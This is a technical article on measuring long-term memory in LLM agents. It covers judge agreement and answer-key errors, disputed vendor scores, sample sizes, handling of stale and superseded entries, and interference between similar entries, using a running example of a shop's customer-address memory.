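Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected if both sides had assigned their labels at random, in the same proportions as they actually did. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The last column of the table below gives *p*ₑ, calculated from *p*ₒ and κ. The table also includes the answer judges in *EvalMem* (2026) and *A-TMA* (2026) and one of the four scores in *StreamMemBench* (2026).

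| Scorer | Agreement | Kappa | Implied chance agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chao and colleagues, judge | 95.8% | 0.92 | 51% |
| *EvalMem*, judge | 96.7% | 0.91 | 63% |
| *A-TMA*, judge | 93.0% | 0.85 | 54% |
| Mishra and Mishra, value tracer | 93% | 0.63 | 81% |
| *StreamMemBench*, fidelity score | 96.1% | 0.70 | 87% |

People marked 107 of STALE's 240 answers right and 133 wrong, so a judge that rejected every answer would have agreed with them 55% of the time. In MERIT's sample of 100 items, the tracer and the human annotator disagreed on seven, each time because the tracer missed a value the annotator had seen. Given the kappa of 0.63, the annotator must have marked either 93 or 14 of the items as "used". A tracer that gave every item the same label could therefore have agreed with the annotator 93% or 86% of the time, respectively.

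The tracer is still useful because the direction of its errors is known. It undercounts use, so MERIT somewhat overstates how often agents ignore a fact they have retrieved. STALE's judge also errs on the strict side, with eight wrong rejections and two wrong acceptances. Its agreement with people was 98.8% on direct questions and 91.3% on tasks, and this lower agreement is one drawback of realistic probes.

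### Wrong keys and disputed scores

Even a good judge will mark a correct answer wrong if the answer key is wrong. penfieldlabs found errors in 99 of 1,540 LoCoMo answers, or 6.4%, so a perfect memory would score about 93.6%. One key names a Ferrari 488 GTB, but the conversation mentions only "this beauty" and the picture's caption mentions only a red sports car. The car's name comes from a search string that no memory system receives. A check like the one in *MemShift* would have caught this error. Another 24 questions attribute a statement to the wrong speaker. *LazyMem* (2026) reports a similar rate, with wrong keys for 19 of the 314 LoCoMo questions examined.

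*Auditing Long-Term Memory Evaluation* (Chanhnourack, 2026) documents one clear error and seven debatable cases in LongMemEval's answer key. In the clear error, the key gives 15 weeks as the time between two events 81 days apart. Chanhnourack checked only questions that one system had failed, so the key may contain more errors. Auditors can also mistake a correct answer for an error. Chanhnourack first listed a second clear error, then found the supposedly missing fact in the conversation. In *RECON* (2026), the majority verdict of human annotators did not match the key on 27 of 200 questions, but a further review found nothing wrong with the key.

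Yadav shows how much the answer key and the judging method together can affect a score. The same MemStrata answers to LoCoMo scored 78.25% when the judge had only the answer key and 90.91% when it could check the key against the conversation. The gap of nearly 13 points is about twice the error rate penfieldlabs found in the key, so wrong keys probably don't explain all of it. Yadav notes that the judge with access to the conversation also accepted some incomplete lists.

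With this much room for interpretation, companies that sell memory systems dispute each other's scores. Mem0 published a comparison in which Zep scored 65.99% on LoCoMo. Zep's *Lies, Damn Lies, & Statistics* reports 75.14% for Zep and about 68% for Mem0's best version. It says Mem0 set Zep up incorrectly by giving both speakers the user's role and putting dates in the message text instead of the field meant for them. The post also corrects an earlier miscalculation of Zep's score. According to *LoCoMo*, a page by another competitor, Hebb Mind, Mem0 replied that the misconfiguration was Zep's, and an audit cut an earlier Zep claim of 84% to 58.44%. Mem0's own results also weaken the case for its system, because putting the whole conversation into the context scored about 73%, more than its best version.

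Even undisputed scores may measure different things. Chanhnourack traced a LongMemEval score of 481 out of 500 to a version of the test that contains only the sessions with the evidence, about two per question instead of 40 to 60. Another system's 94.87% is the average of its scores on categories of unequal size; the system answered 468 of the 500 questions correctly, or 93.6%. Vectorize's *MemPalace Benchmarks Debunked*, also by a competitor, reports that MemPalace's 96.6% for retrieval came from an ordinary vector search. Turning on one of the product's own features lowered the score to 89.4%, and turning on another instead lowered it to 84.2%.

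### How many probes a comparison needs

Even if everyone agrees on the answer key and the judge, the difference between two memory systems may still be due to chance. Yadav compared MemStrata with a competing system, Letta, on the same 500 LongMemEval questions, using the same model to write the answers. Only MemStrata was right on *b* = 41 questions, and only Letta was right on *c* = 16. On the other 443, both were right or both were wrong.

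difference = (*b* − *c*) ÷ *n* = (41 − 16) ÷ 500 = 5.0 points

standard error = √(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)² ÷ *n*) ÷ *n* = √(57 − 1.25) ÷ 500 ≈ 1.5 points

95% confidence interval = 5.0 ± 1.96 × 1.49 ≈ 2.1 to 7.9 points

The interval excludes zero, so luck in the choice of questions is unlikely to explain the difference. (Yadav got 2.0 to 7.8 by resampling the histories.) If each system had answered a separate set of 500 questions, the same scores would have given a wider interval, from 1.3 to 8.7. This is another reason to fix the seed and give every system the same probes.

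The same arithmetic shows how many probes to plan for. Suppose two systems again differ on 11.4% of the probes, and the tester wants an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% level:

| True difference | Probes needed, roughly |
|---|---|
| 10 points | 90 |
| 5 points | 360 |
| 2 points | 2,200 |
| 1 point | 8,900 |

When Chanhnourack had a judge mark the same 500 answers a second time, three of the marks changed, so a lead of one or two questions means very little.

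These numbers hold only if probes fail independently, which they often don't. An agent that never saved Hanna's move will fail every probe that depends on it. LoCoMo's 1,540 questions come from only ten conversations. A standard correction divides the number of questions by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of questions per conversation and ρ is the correlation between results within one. With *m* = 154 and an assumed ρ of just 0.05, the 1,540 questions give about as much information as 180 independent ones. Mishra and Mishra allow for this by resampling whole groups of linked sessions when they compute their intervals. For the shop's test, 100 short histories with four probes each would give a more reliable comparison than one long history with 400.

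## Measuring out-of-date entries

A tester who knows when each fact changed can count the stale entries in an agent's store. How often the agent relies on one is a separate count:

stale share = entries that give an outdated value as current ÷ all entries that give a value as current

stale reliance = probes on which the agent uses the old value ÷ probes whose right answer has changed

Just before Hanna orders the lamp in session 8 of the shop's test history, an append-only store contains four addresses. Hanna's old address is stale, so the stale share is 25%. A store that did not record her new address contains three addresses, one of them stale, so its stale share is 33%. The shares are similar, but the agent could print the right label only with the append-only store.

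### Stale entries and stale answers

An agent's accuracy can vary widely even when the share of out-of-date entries in its store stays the same. *StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) uses Wikidata facts that changed between 2010 and 2020, such as which team a cyclist rides for. For the 468 facts in the final test, a store that keeps every statement has 995 entries, roughly half of them out of date. Murshed arranged the search so that the current statement came first for 99% of the questions, then had the open model Qwen2.5-14B answer from the top five results. With the store unchanged, the model answered 33% of the questions correctly when the context left out the dates and 98% when each statement came with its year.

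Reliance also depends on whether the agent has anything better to go on. Hu and Ramachandran (2026), in *The Memory Trust Gap*, tested four Qwen3 models, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, on tasks such as booking a user's usual airline. When an outdated note was the only source, the models followed it 92–100% of the time, which is hardly the model's fault. When the prompt also contained the current value from an authoritative source, the three larger models ignored a plain outdated note completely. Hu and Ramachandran therefore report the net effect of memory separately from reliance:

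net effect = accuracy with the memory − accuracy without it

Even a small share of out-of-date entries can make an agent perform much worse than it would with no memory. In *When Memory Lies* (Sun and Zhang, 2026), agents crossed a grid of 64 squares, some safe ice and some lethal holes, with one memory entry per square. After the memory was filled, the software turned some ice into holes and some holes into ice, which made 14% of the entries false on average. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, fell into a hole in 28.0% of attempts with no memory and in 74.4% with the partly false memory, although the prompt showed it the whole current grid at every step.

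Sun and Zhang then had the model compare the entries with the current grid and remove those it judged false. Deaths fell to 31.6%, and removing exactly the false entries did not reduce them significantly further. This check works only if the model can read the current state. When the grid was a picture instead of text, GLM-5.1's F1 score for finding false entries (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) fell from about 0.90 to 0.07, while Qwen3.6-Plus stayed near 0.89. The study can show only harm from memory, because an agent that sees the whole grid doesn't need memory.

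How a tester should look for stale entries depends on how the change reaches the agent:

| Kind of change | Example | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Stated | "I've moved, send parcels to 9 Station Road" | share of probes that bring up the current value, the old value or something unrelated |
| Implied | a new lease in another city | share of these changes after which the agent stops treating the old fact as true |
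| Affects a different fact | a broken leg and a cycling commute | share of the dependent entries that the agent marks for review |

### When someone states the change

Murshed labels the top search result for each question *current* if it gives the right value, *stale* if it gives an earlier value of the right fact, and a *miss* if it is about another fact. An ordinary embedding search returned a current statement for 46% of the questions, a stale one for 53% and a miss for 1%. The questions name the cyclist and not the team, so the old and new statements match them about equally well.

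Sorting the top two results by date raised the current share to 93%. But when the context showed no dates, Qwen2.5-14B's accuracy fell from 56% to 33%, while GLM-4.6's rose from 61% to 68%. The old statement was still among the five results, and their order affected the answers. When Murshed reversed the order, date sorting raised Qwen2.5-14B's accuracy by 14 points instead of lowering it by 23. Murshed therefore adds contamination@k, the share of questions for which the top k results include both a current and a stale version of the fact. It was 97% with date sorting and 0% with a store that overwrote old values. With that store, Qwen2.5-14B answered 98% of questions correctly.

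Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues (2026), in *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*, isolated the effect of a single obsolete fact. They used the forgetting task from MemoryAgentBench, in which facts are numbered and a higher-numbered fact replaces a lower-numbered one. For each of 74 questions, they gave the model the newest version of the fact and three unrelated statements, then repeated the test with the obsolete version in place of one unrelated statement. Accuracy fell from 100% to 44.6% for Qwen2.5-7B and to 87.8% for Qwen3-14B. All 50 wrong answers across the two models gave the obsolete value, although the prompt explained the numbering.

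Retrieving more text didn't help either. When Poikarayil and colleagues raised the limit on retrieved text from 64 to 512 tokens, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on 100 questions fell from 45% to 32%, even though the newest fact was in the results every time.

The task probably exaggerates the effect, because its updates are deliberately false. The store first gives Pierre Beaumarchais as the author of *The Marriage of Figaro* and later "updates" this to Thomas Kyd, so the obsolete value matches the model's general knowledge. The model has no such prior knowledge of Hanna's old address. Poikarayil and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and suggest repeating the test with unfamiliar names.

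A possible repair is to let a fixed rule choose the newest value. *Reliable Post-Retrieval Assembly for Agent Memory* (Reddy and Challaram, 2026), first circulated as *Don't Ask the LLM to Track Freshness*, describes such a method. A model reads the ten retrieved statements and lists every candidate answer with its number, and a line of code then picks the answer with the highest number. On the longest version of the forgetting task (262,000 tokens), the method scored 82% with GPT-4o-mini and 93% with GPT-4o. The best result in the benchmark's own comparison was 60%, from GPT-4o with the whole history in context.

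The original title gives the rule too much credit, as the comparison with GPT-4o-mini shows:

| Method | Average over four history lengths | Longest history |
|---|---|---|
| The model answers directly | 67.2% | 61% |
| The model lists candidates, then a model picks the newest | 76.0% | 82% |
| The model lists candidates, then code picks the newest | 78.0% | 82% |

The code adds two points on average and nothing on the longest history. Most of the gain comes from having the model list the candidates before one is chosen, although the direct answers also used a different prompt and more random sampling. The method didn't improve answers about ordinary conversations. It got 26 of 45 LongMemEval questions about updated facts right, while direct answers got 29. It also needs a version number or date on every entry, and because it always picks the newest value, it can't answer questions about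 earlier ones.

If each fact has a clear slot, overwriting the old value may be enough. In *TEPA* (2026), a system that revokes outdated entries and a store that kept only the last value written both scored 89% on a short version of the same task. An append-only store scored 58%.

The difficulty is recognizing that two statements are about the same fact. Murshed tested this by using a person's full name only in the first statement and a short form afterwards, so that "Marcelo Ebrard" became "Ebrard". A store that matched full names exactly returned the current value first for 97% of the questions when every statement used the full name, but for only 17% with short forms. Hanna's "I've moved" doesn't include a surname, so a shop that tests its agent only on neatly worded updates will overestimate how well it handles them in practice.

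### When the change is only implied

People often imply that something has changed without saying so. STALE, a benchmark by Chao and colleagues, covers such cases with 400 scenarios, each pairing an old statement with a later one that makes it untrue without explicitly contradicting it. Half are *Type I* conflicts, in which both statements concern the same fact, as when a user who lives in Seattle later mentions setting up utilities for a new apartment in Portland. The other half are *Type II*, in which the later statement changes one fact and thereby makes another untrue, as when the leg cast rules out the cycling commute.

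A language model wrote the old statements, and another wrote the later ones under instructions to avoid words such as "no longer". A model and then a member of the research team checked each pair. The histories average about 152,000 tokens. Each scenario has the same three probes as the cyclist example (a direct question, a request that assumes the old fact, and a request for advice), for a total of 1,200 queries.

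Chao and colleagues published their results in May 2026. The newest models they tested, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, dated from February and March of that year. The table gives the share of responses that passed:

| System | Direct: Type I | Direct: Type II | Assumed: Type I | Assumed: Type II | Advice: Type I | Advice: Type II | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92.0% | 69.0% | 30.0% | 14.0% | 71.0% | 55.0% | 55.2% |
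| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.0% | 42.0% | 4.0% | 3.5% | 39.0% | 23.0% | 31.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 41.0% | 25.0% | 1.5% | 1.5% | 42.0% | 23.5% | 22.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 35.0% | 9.0% | 2.0% | 2.0% | 29.0% | 17.0% | 15.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 30.0% | 9.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 11.0% | 1.5% | 8.7% |
| LightMem with GPT-4o-mini | 52.5% | 21.5% | 1.0% | 0.5% | 23.5% | 7.5% | 17.8% |
| CUPMem with GPT-4o-mini | 91.0% | 89.0% | 78.0% | 75.0% | 32.0% | 43.0% | 68.0% |

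The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, recognized 92% of the Type I changes when asked directly, but objected only 30% of the time when a request assumed the old state. For example, it typically answered correctly that the user had left Seattle, but still helped with a plan that depended on living there. It did worse on Type II changes with every kind of probe.

An agent can fail on STALE without relying on an old value. Under the marking instructions, it also fails if its advice is too vague or if it answers a direct question by saying it doesn't know. The requests with a false assumption are debatable too. "Since the user rides a bike every day" is a statement about the user made after the accident, so an agent might reasonably conclude that the leg has healed. Some Type II inferences are also uncertain. In one example, a user who had settled in Portland finds a bark scorpion in a boot during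 relentless dry heat. The agent should infer that the user has moved, but the user might just be on vacation. On direct questions, the marking allows for this uncertainty by accepting an answer that the old fact may no longer hold.

Later scores are hard to compare with these. Sun and He (2026), in *When Memory Updates but Behavior Does Not*, ran all 400 scenarios with Claude Sonnet 5, a newer model, and got 39.5% overall. Sonnet 5 passed 21.5% of the Type I requests that assumed the old state and 12.5% of the Type II ones. However, it saw only about 5,700 tokens selected by a search, while Gemini 3.1 Pro had the entire history. The search found both the old and the new statement in only 58% of cases. *TRACE* (2026) reports 91% and 90% for its own method of managing valid and invalid memories on two groups of 64 Type II scenarios, using a Gemini model whose version the results table doesn't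 give. These papers appeared in August and September 2026, so they don't cover models released since.

### The new fact was there, but the old one stayed in force

Of five existing memory systems added to GPT-4o-mini, only LightMem clearly beat the model without a memory system, scoring 17.8% against 8.7%. Chao and colleagues examined LightMem's internal workings to see why it still failed so often.

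For direct questions, LightMem's search returned the new statement among its top 20 results in 77.5% of cases. Even then, 56.1% of the answers were wrong. The search found the new statement equally often for requests that assumed the old state, and 99.0% of those responses failed. For requests for advice, it found the new statement in 67.8% of cases, and 78.6% of the responses failed. The search also ranked the old statement first for 88% of the direct questions and the new one first for only 5%.

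The problem arose when LightMem saved the new statement, which is when it looks up related entries and checks whether any need updating. The top three results included the outdated entry in 60.5% of cases, but LightMem marked only 3.3% of those entries for an update, or about 2% of all the changes. The store therefore usually kept both the old and new statements, and GPT-4o-mini had to choose between them each time someone asked.

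CUPMem, a prototype by the same researchers, does that sorting when it saves. A model extracts changes in the user's situation from each new session and looks for older entries that they might affect, including entries on related subjects. For example, if the user moves, it reviews the entry about their commute. For each old entry, it then decides whether to keep it, mark it as stale, replace it, or record that the current value is unknown. When the user asks a question, the answering model receives these decisions along with the facts, so it can reject a request based on a stale fact.

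With GPT-4o-mini, this raised the overall score from 8.7% to 68.0%. Better retrieval can't explain the gain, because both statements were always in the model's context in the runs that scored 8.7%. The improvement was especially large on requests with a false assumption, from 0% to 78% and 75%. But CUPMem passed only 32% of the Type I advice requests and 43% of the Type II ones, less than Gemini 3.1 Pro did with no memory system.

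This result also comes from a benchmark that CUPMem's own designers built. CUPMem depends on a predefined list of life areas, such as health and routine. The designers wrote this list separately from the one they used to generate the scenarios and fixed it before testing, but both cover everyday personal facts. Each scenario cost about $0.37 to run with CUPMem, compared with $0.02 with LightMem.

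Sun and He suggest that the weakness on advice arises because advice can depend on an outdated assumption without stating it, as when a list of weekend ideas depends on the user living in Seattle. Many checking methods list the claims in a draft answer and compare them with the evidence. When GPT-5.5 did this, it found the outdated assumption in 88% of drafts answering direct questions and in all drafts answering requests that stated the assumption, but in only 38% of drafts giving advice.

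Their system, StateAuditor, also works in the other direction, listing what has changed in the user's life and checking the draft against each change. With drafts from Claude Sonnet 5, it raised the overall score from 39.5% to 73.6%. The advice score rose from 63.5% to 80.5% on Type I and from 49.0% to 75.5% on Type II. An earlier version scored 68.6%. The newer version adds a step that links each change to dated quotations from the history. A control with the same evidence and number of calls but without that step scored 69.2%. On a harder set of 120 scenarios, the audit brought no significant gain.

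### When one change undoes other facts

Hanna's move might also outdate an entry that says the neighbor at number 16 takes in her parcels. Her message doesn't mention the neighbor, so replacing the address leaves that entry as it was. To measure this, the tester needs an answer key that says which entries depend on which:

affected-entry recall = dependent entries the agent marked ÷ dependent entries the change affected

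*PACMI* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses this measure and proposes a repair. PACMI stores entries as a network with "supports" and "used by" links. When new evidence replaces an entry, PACMI marks it as *superseded* and follows its links. It marks entries that the old one supported as *needs verification*, and decisions based on those entries as *historical only*. Everything else stays *active*. In Hanna's case, the neighbor entry would need verification, and a past decision to leave parcels next door would become historical only. Her preference for email would remain active.

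The test has 100 cases with three questions each: one about the present, one that assumes the old fact, and one about the past. With DeepSeek V4 Pro writing the answers, PACMI got 99% right (3 errors) and the best alternative got 90% right (29 errors). The whole difference came from the questions that assumed the old fact.

Following the links contributed little to this result. Without that step PACMI made 11 errors instead of 3. The published p-value fits a case in which the two versions failed on 14 different questions. If each of those failures were equally likely to fall on either version, a split at least as uneven as 3 to 11 would have the probability

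*p* = 2 × (1 + 14 + 91 + 364) ÷ 2¹⁴ ≈ 0.057

which just misses the usual 5% threshold. A separate step, which checks whether a question assumes a superseded fact, mattered far more. Without it, PACMI failed 50 of the 100 questions of that kind instead of 3.

Two features of the test limit what it can show about chains. Each case has only six older entries and the search returns five results, so the answering model usually receives the new evidence regardless of what PACMI has marked. Human annotators also supplied the links, so PACMI's 100% affected-entry recall only confirms, as Wang and colleagues point out, that the software follows the links it is given. An agent in a real shop would have to infer that the neighbor entry depends on the address.

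### Deleting old values or marking them as past

The experiments so far seem to favor deletion. One obsolete statement more than halved Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy, and deleting obsolete entries prevents this. Deletion also keeps the store small. In Murshed's test, overwriting left 467 entries, compared with 995 in an append-only store.

But some questions are about the past, like Hanna's question about her March parcel or the MINTEVAL questions about earlier versions. Wang and colleagues found that when a model rewrote old entries in place and the old values were lost, the method answered only 42% of the questions about the past. An ordinary search over unchanged entries answered all of them.

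Overwriting also forces a choice between conflicting reports before there is evidence to show which is right. *MoM* (2026) gives an agent two reports that put the same object in different places, with nothing to show which is correct until a later check. With a store that recorded both reports as disputed, 97.9% of answers after the check were correct. With Graphiti, the graph memory behind Zep, which usually dropped one report on arrival, 39.3% were correct.

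Marking out-of-date entries helps only if the search uses the marks. Murshed found that Graphiti correctly marked 157 of 179 superseded facts as invalid, but its default search did not use the marks and returned the current value first for 35% of the questions. When Murshed put the valid facts first, that share rose to 83%, and Qwen2.5-14B's accuracy rose from 59% to 89%.

Labels that mark facts as outdated also have to be accurate. *When Should LLM Agents Forget?* compares three ways of giving the same facts to GPT-4o-mini: a plain list, a list that labels and reorders outdated facts, and a list that leaves them out unless the question is about the past. With perfect labels, leaving outdated facts out beat the plain list by 18.6 points, and labeling them beat it by 15.7. With about 39% of the labels wrong, leaving facts out did 9.8 points worse than the plain list, and labeling did 11.8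 points worse even though it kept the mislabeled facts in the context.

Dates can mislead models in the same way. In their strongest condition, Hu and Ramachandran made an outdated note look newer than the current source. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, which had ignored a plain outdated note, followed this one every time. The larger models were misled because they read the dates correctly. An agent creates such a note when it copies an old address into a new summary and the software stamps the summary with today's date.

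On this evidence, it is better to keep old values in the store, mark when they were true, and leave them out of the context unless the question concerns the past. This avoids most of the harm that obsolete facts do in the context, while preserving the record and allowing a mistaken mark to be reversed. However, it takes more storage, and the software has to recognize which questions are about the past. If a customer asks the shop to erase an address, the shop has to delete it instead.

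### Discarding entries that are still true

An agent can also be too quick to treat its entries as outdated. STALE doesn't measure this, because all 1,200 queries concern a fact that has changed, so an agent that doubted everything it remembered would do well on the direct questions. PACMI's test includes a similar but unaffected entry in every case, and none of the methods wrongly marked one as outdated. But every entry linked to the changed fact is affected, so the test doesn't measure whether an agent would wrongly mark a linked entry that is unaffected.

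Two rates are useful here:

unsafe-deletion rate = deletions that were wrong ÷ all deletions

wrongful loss = valid entries deleted ÷ all valid entries

*DyadMem* (2026) reports the unsafe-deletion rate, which is the share of deleted entries that were still valid. The rate is undefined for an agent that deletes nothing, and it can be low even when an agent deletes much of its valid memory. For example, if an agent deletes 1,000 entries and 100 of them were valid, the rate is only 10%, but if the store had just 200 valid entries, the agent has deleted half of them.

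*Personalized State-Transition-Aware Memory for Clinical Agents* (2026) reports results for a simple rule that deleted archived entries, except diagnoses, whose status was neither ongoing nor historical. The rule removed 83% of the entries that were safe to forget, but only 42% of the entries it deleted were safe to forget. The deleted entries included 264 of the 617 labeled as never to be forgotten.

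A language model can also delete the wrong facts. Murshed rebuilt ERASE, a published method in which a model reviews the five stored facts closest to each new one and keeps, rewrites or deletes them. With GLM-4.6 making the decisions, the current value ranked first in the search results for 95% of the questions. With Qwen2.5-14B, it ranked first for 85%, and for 13% of the facts no version appeared in the results. Qwen2.5-14B had deleted facts about people whom the new statement didn't mention.

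*When Should LLM Agents Forget?* measures the effect of each kind of mistake. With Claude Haiku 4.5 and a 20% error rate, filtering out outdated facts still scored 18.0 points higher than a plain list when the errors kept outdated facts, but only 4.7 points higher when they removed current facts. At a 40% error rate, filtering scored 10.7 points higher when the errors kept outdated facts and 3.3 points lower when they removed current ones, though that loss was within the margin of error.

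A designer can turn this imbalance into a rule. Let *q* be the probability that an entry is out of date, *L* the cost of losing a true entry and *K* the cost of keeping a false one. Deleting has the lower expected cost when (1 − *q*)*L* < *qK*, that is, when

*q* > *L* ÷ (*L* + *K*)

If losing a true entry is three times as bad as keeping an outdated one, the agent should delete an entry only when it is more than 75% sure the entry is outdated. Marking an entry as outdated instead of deleting it lowers *L*, because someone can restore the entry, so the agent can mark entries on weaker evidence than it would need to delete them.

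Some methods avoid incorrect changes by deciding less often. In *Deterministic Conflict Resolution for Shared Memory in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), a rule-based system made 67.8% fewer incorrect overwrites on one test and 45.3% fewer on another than a store that always keeps the last value, but it also settled fewer conflicts. A tester therefore has to report missed changes as well as incorrect ones.

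Sun and He do this for StateAuditor with another 277 items, 237 of which contain no change that should affect the answer. The earlier version detected 97.5% of the true changes but wrongly treated valid facts as outdated in 5–58% of cases, depending on the kind of item. The newer version reduced those false alarms to 0–5% but detected only 87.5% of the true changes. It also rewrote 80% of the answers that needed no correction, mostly to add a question asking the user to confirm something. When Sun and He restricted it to repairs, that share fell to 3%, and its score on STALE fell from 73.6% to 72.3%.

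## Measuring interference between similar entries

Jonas Lind's address is correct, so it would stay in the shop's memory store even if every stale entry were removed. The agent can still mistake it for his sister's address. To measure interference, a tester has to find out how much worse such entries make the agent perform, and whether they do so during the search or after it.

### Where entries compete

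As the search for Hanna's address showed, similar entries can crowd each other out of the top k results, and a larger k only moves the interference into the model's context. A tester therefore needs to measure interference in the search results separately from interference in the context.

*When Context Changes* (2026) compares the competition between old and new statements in a model's context with a distinction psychologists drew in the 1960s between information that is available in memory and information a person can access. The comparison is limited because both statements remain fully visible in the context.

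Competing entries can make a memory store seem to forget facts as they age. *The Price of Meaning* (2026) describes a simulated store, searched by embeddings, in which the chance of retrieving a fact fell with its age *t* roughly as *t*⁻ᵇ. With 10,000 competing entries, *b* was 0.44, so each doubling of a fact's age cut the chance by about 26%. With no competing entries, *b* was below 0.01 and old facts were almost as easy to find as new ones. The exact value of *b* depends partly on how the simulation models time, but the contrast suggests that old entries in such a store are hard to find mainly because other entries compete with them.

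### Adding rivals to a fixed target

The basic measurement keeps the question and the right entry the same, adds more and more rivals, and plots two quantities against the number of rivals *n*:

accuracy(*n*) = probes answered correctly with *n* rivals ÷ all probes with *n* rivals

rival share(*n*) = wrong answers that name a rival ÷ all wrong answers with *n* rivals

If accuracy falls and most of the wrong answers name a rival, interference is the likely cause. But adding rivals also makes the store larger, which could do harm by itself. The tester therefore repeats the test with the same number of neutral entries:

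interference(*n*) = accuracy with *n* neutral entries − accuracy with *n* rivals

Ding, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Controlled Memory Interference in Continual LLM Agents*, apply this design to a memory store. They took 50 cases from MemoryArena's travel tasks in which a new preference had replaced a traveler's old one. They added 0, 2, 4 or 8 entries of a single kind to each case: neutral, unrelated, repeating the old history, or giving a conflicting value for the same preference. A search then returned the top three entries to the model.

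Adding neutral entries had little effect, but repeated history and conflicting values made the agent much less likely to adopt the new preference, so the kind of entry mattered more than the number. Keyword search was especially sensitive to repeated wording and direct conflicts, while embedding search was affected more by having many related entries close to the right one.

To separate the two places where interference acts, Ding and colleagues split accuracy into two factors:

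P(correct) = P(right entry retrieved) × P(correct, given that the right entry was retrieved)

They also report accuracy for cases in which the search returned both the right entry and a rival. A low first factor means that rivals are keeping the right entry out of the search results. A low second factor means that the model has the right entry and still answers wrongly. Rivals are a more likely cause of these errors if accuracy is especially low when the search also returned one.

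Such a test needs enough rivals to push the right entry out of the search results. Suppose each rival has a 30% chance of outscoring the right entry, independently of the others. With two rivals, a top-3 search always returns the right entry, so a tester who stopped there would wrongly conclude that rivals can't keep it out of the results. With four rivals, the search returns the right entry 92% of the time, and with eight, only 55% of the time.

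Psychologists have a formula for a similar decline, the *fan effect*, in which a person finds a fact harder to recall the more facts share its cue. *The Interference Gap* (2026) applies it to retrieval systems:

*d*′(*f*) = *d*′₀ − (α/σ) ln *f*

Here *f* is the number of entries that share the cue, *d*′ measures how well the system can tell the right entry from the others, *d*′₀ is the value of *d*′ with no competition, and α/σ sets how fast *d*′ falls as *f* grows. A *d*′ of 2 corresponds to about 84% accuracy and a *d*′ of 1 to about 69%. If α/σ were 0.5, *d*′ would fall from 2 to 1 once about seven entries shared the cue. Every doubling of *f* lowers *d*′ by the same amount, so the first few competing entries each reduce it more than later ones do.

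The competitors' similarity to the right entry should matter too, but the evidence is mixed. In *The Geometry of Forgetting* (2026), competitors from the same article produced steeper forgetting than competitors from other articles (*b* = 0.161 against 0.132), though the confidence intervals overlap. In a separate test with a small embedding model, retrieval failed completely once each target had 20 or more competitors from its own article. A shop that changes its embedding model should therefore repeat the measurement.

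### Hundreds of updates to the same key

Wang and Sun measured interference within a model's context, without search. In their test, PI-LLM, a model reads a stream of updates to 46 keys, which are categories such as "visual art" or "landform". Each key receives between 3 and 400 values, and the updates to different keys are shuffled together. The model then has to give the last value of every key.

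Accuracy fell roughly in a straight line against the logarithm of the number of updates:

accuracy(*n*) ≈ *a* − *b* log *n*

On such a line, a model that goes from 100% with 3 updates to 0% with 400 loses about 14 points each time the number of updates doubles. Most of the medium-sized models reached 0% by 400 updates, while the largest fell more slowly.

After the first few updates, the wrong answers were mostly values from just before the latest update. With more updates, models gave much older values, and at the highest loads they increasingly gave values that had never appeared in the stream. The rival share can therefore drop when interference is worst, which is a reason to plot it alongside accuracy rather than instead of it.

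More updates also make the input longer. To rule out length as the cause, Wang and Sun kept the stream the same and changed only how many keys the model had to report. Llama 4 Maverick's accuracy was almost perfect with two keys and below 5% with 46, so length can't be the whole explanation. But the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of competing earlier values either, because each key had the same number of them in both conditions. It varied how much the model had to track and report at once. An agent that needs only Hanna's address has an easier task than the one in PI-LLM's main test.

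The order of the updates also mattered. When the updates were not shuffled, accuracy stayed near 100% up to a threshold value of *n*, which differed between models, and then dropped abruptly to almost zero. A tester who tried only a few values of *n* could easily miss this threshold.

Instructing the model to disregard all earlier updates to a key improved accuracy by less than 10 points at 100 updates, and the errors then clustered around the values just before the instruction. Inserting a fake exchange into the stream helped more. In it, a user asked for the current values and an assistant answered, as if that task were finished. With this exchange, Gemini 2.0 Flash did as well at 150 updates as it normally did at 30 to 45. But the method works by making the model discount everything before the exchange, including old facts that the agent may still need.

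Wang and Sun finished their tests in May 2025, so their accuracy figures describe old models. The design is still useful because a tester can rerun the tests on any model and summarize the result as the area under the curve of accuracy against the logarithm of the number of updates.

### The first value and the latest

PI-LLM tests only proactive interference. *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last* (Chattaraj and Raj, 2026) also tests retroactive interference by asking for both the first and the latest value of each key in the same stream. It compares 39 models at six levels, from 3 to 300 values per key.

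When models were asked for a key's first value, average accuracy was 94% with 3 values per key, 96% with 50, 73% with 100 and 25% with 300. When they were asked for the latest value, it fell from 94% to 3%. Chattaraj and Raj also gave each model an area score on each question, with a maximum of about 188. All 39 models scored higher on the first value, by 69.5 points on average. Proactive interference therefore lowered scores more than retroactive interference in every model, whereas people in comparable experiments usually show the opposite.

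The size of the gap varied enormously:

| Model | First value | Latest value |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 186.4 | 22.0 |
| GPT-5 | 186.4 | 99.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 162.5 | 123.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 178.4 | 170.3 |

Claude Opus 4.5 had almost no gap, so a large gap isn't inevitable in this kind of model. At least one entry in the results looks wrong. GPT-5's score is listed as 186.4, which is close to the maximum, but the paper also reports that GPT-5 was 38% accurate on the first value with 300 values per key, which would put the score at about 182 or less. An error of that size wouldn't change which question GPT-5 did worse on.

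The paper's claim that larger models resist only retroactive interference is less well supported, because it relies on estimated sizes for proprietary models. Those estimates put both GPT-5 and GPT-5-nano at 2.5 trillion parameters.

Chattaraj and Raj also report that more than 97% of incorrect retrievals carried no signal of uncertainty. They classified 15,162 errors, and the only explicit refusals they report are 8.6% of the cases in which a model produced no value when asked for the latest one. That is roughly 360 refusals, or 2.4% of all errors, which fits the 97%. But in about 45% of the errors the model gave no value for the key, and a missing value is itself a warning. In slightly more than half, it gave another value of the same key. Those errors are the dangerous ones for the shop, because a label with Hanna's old address looks like any other label.

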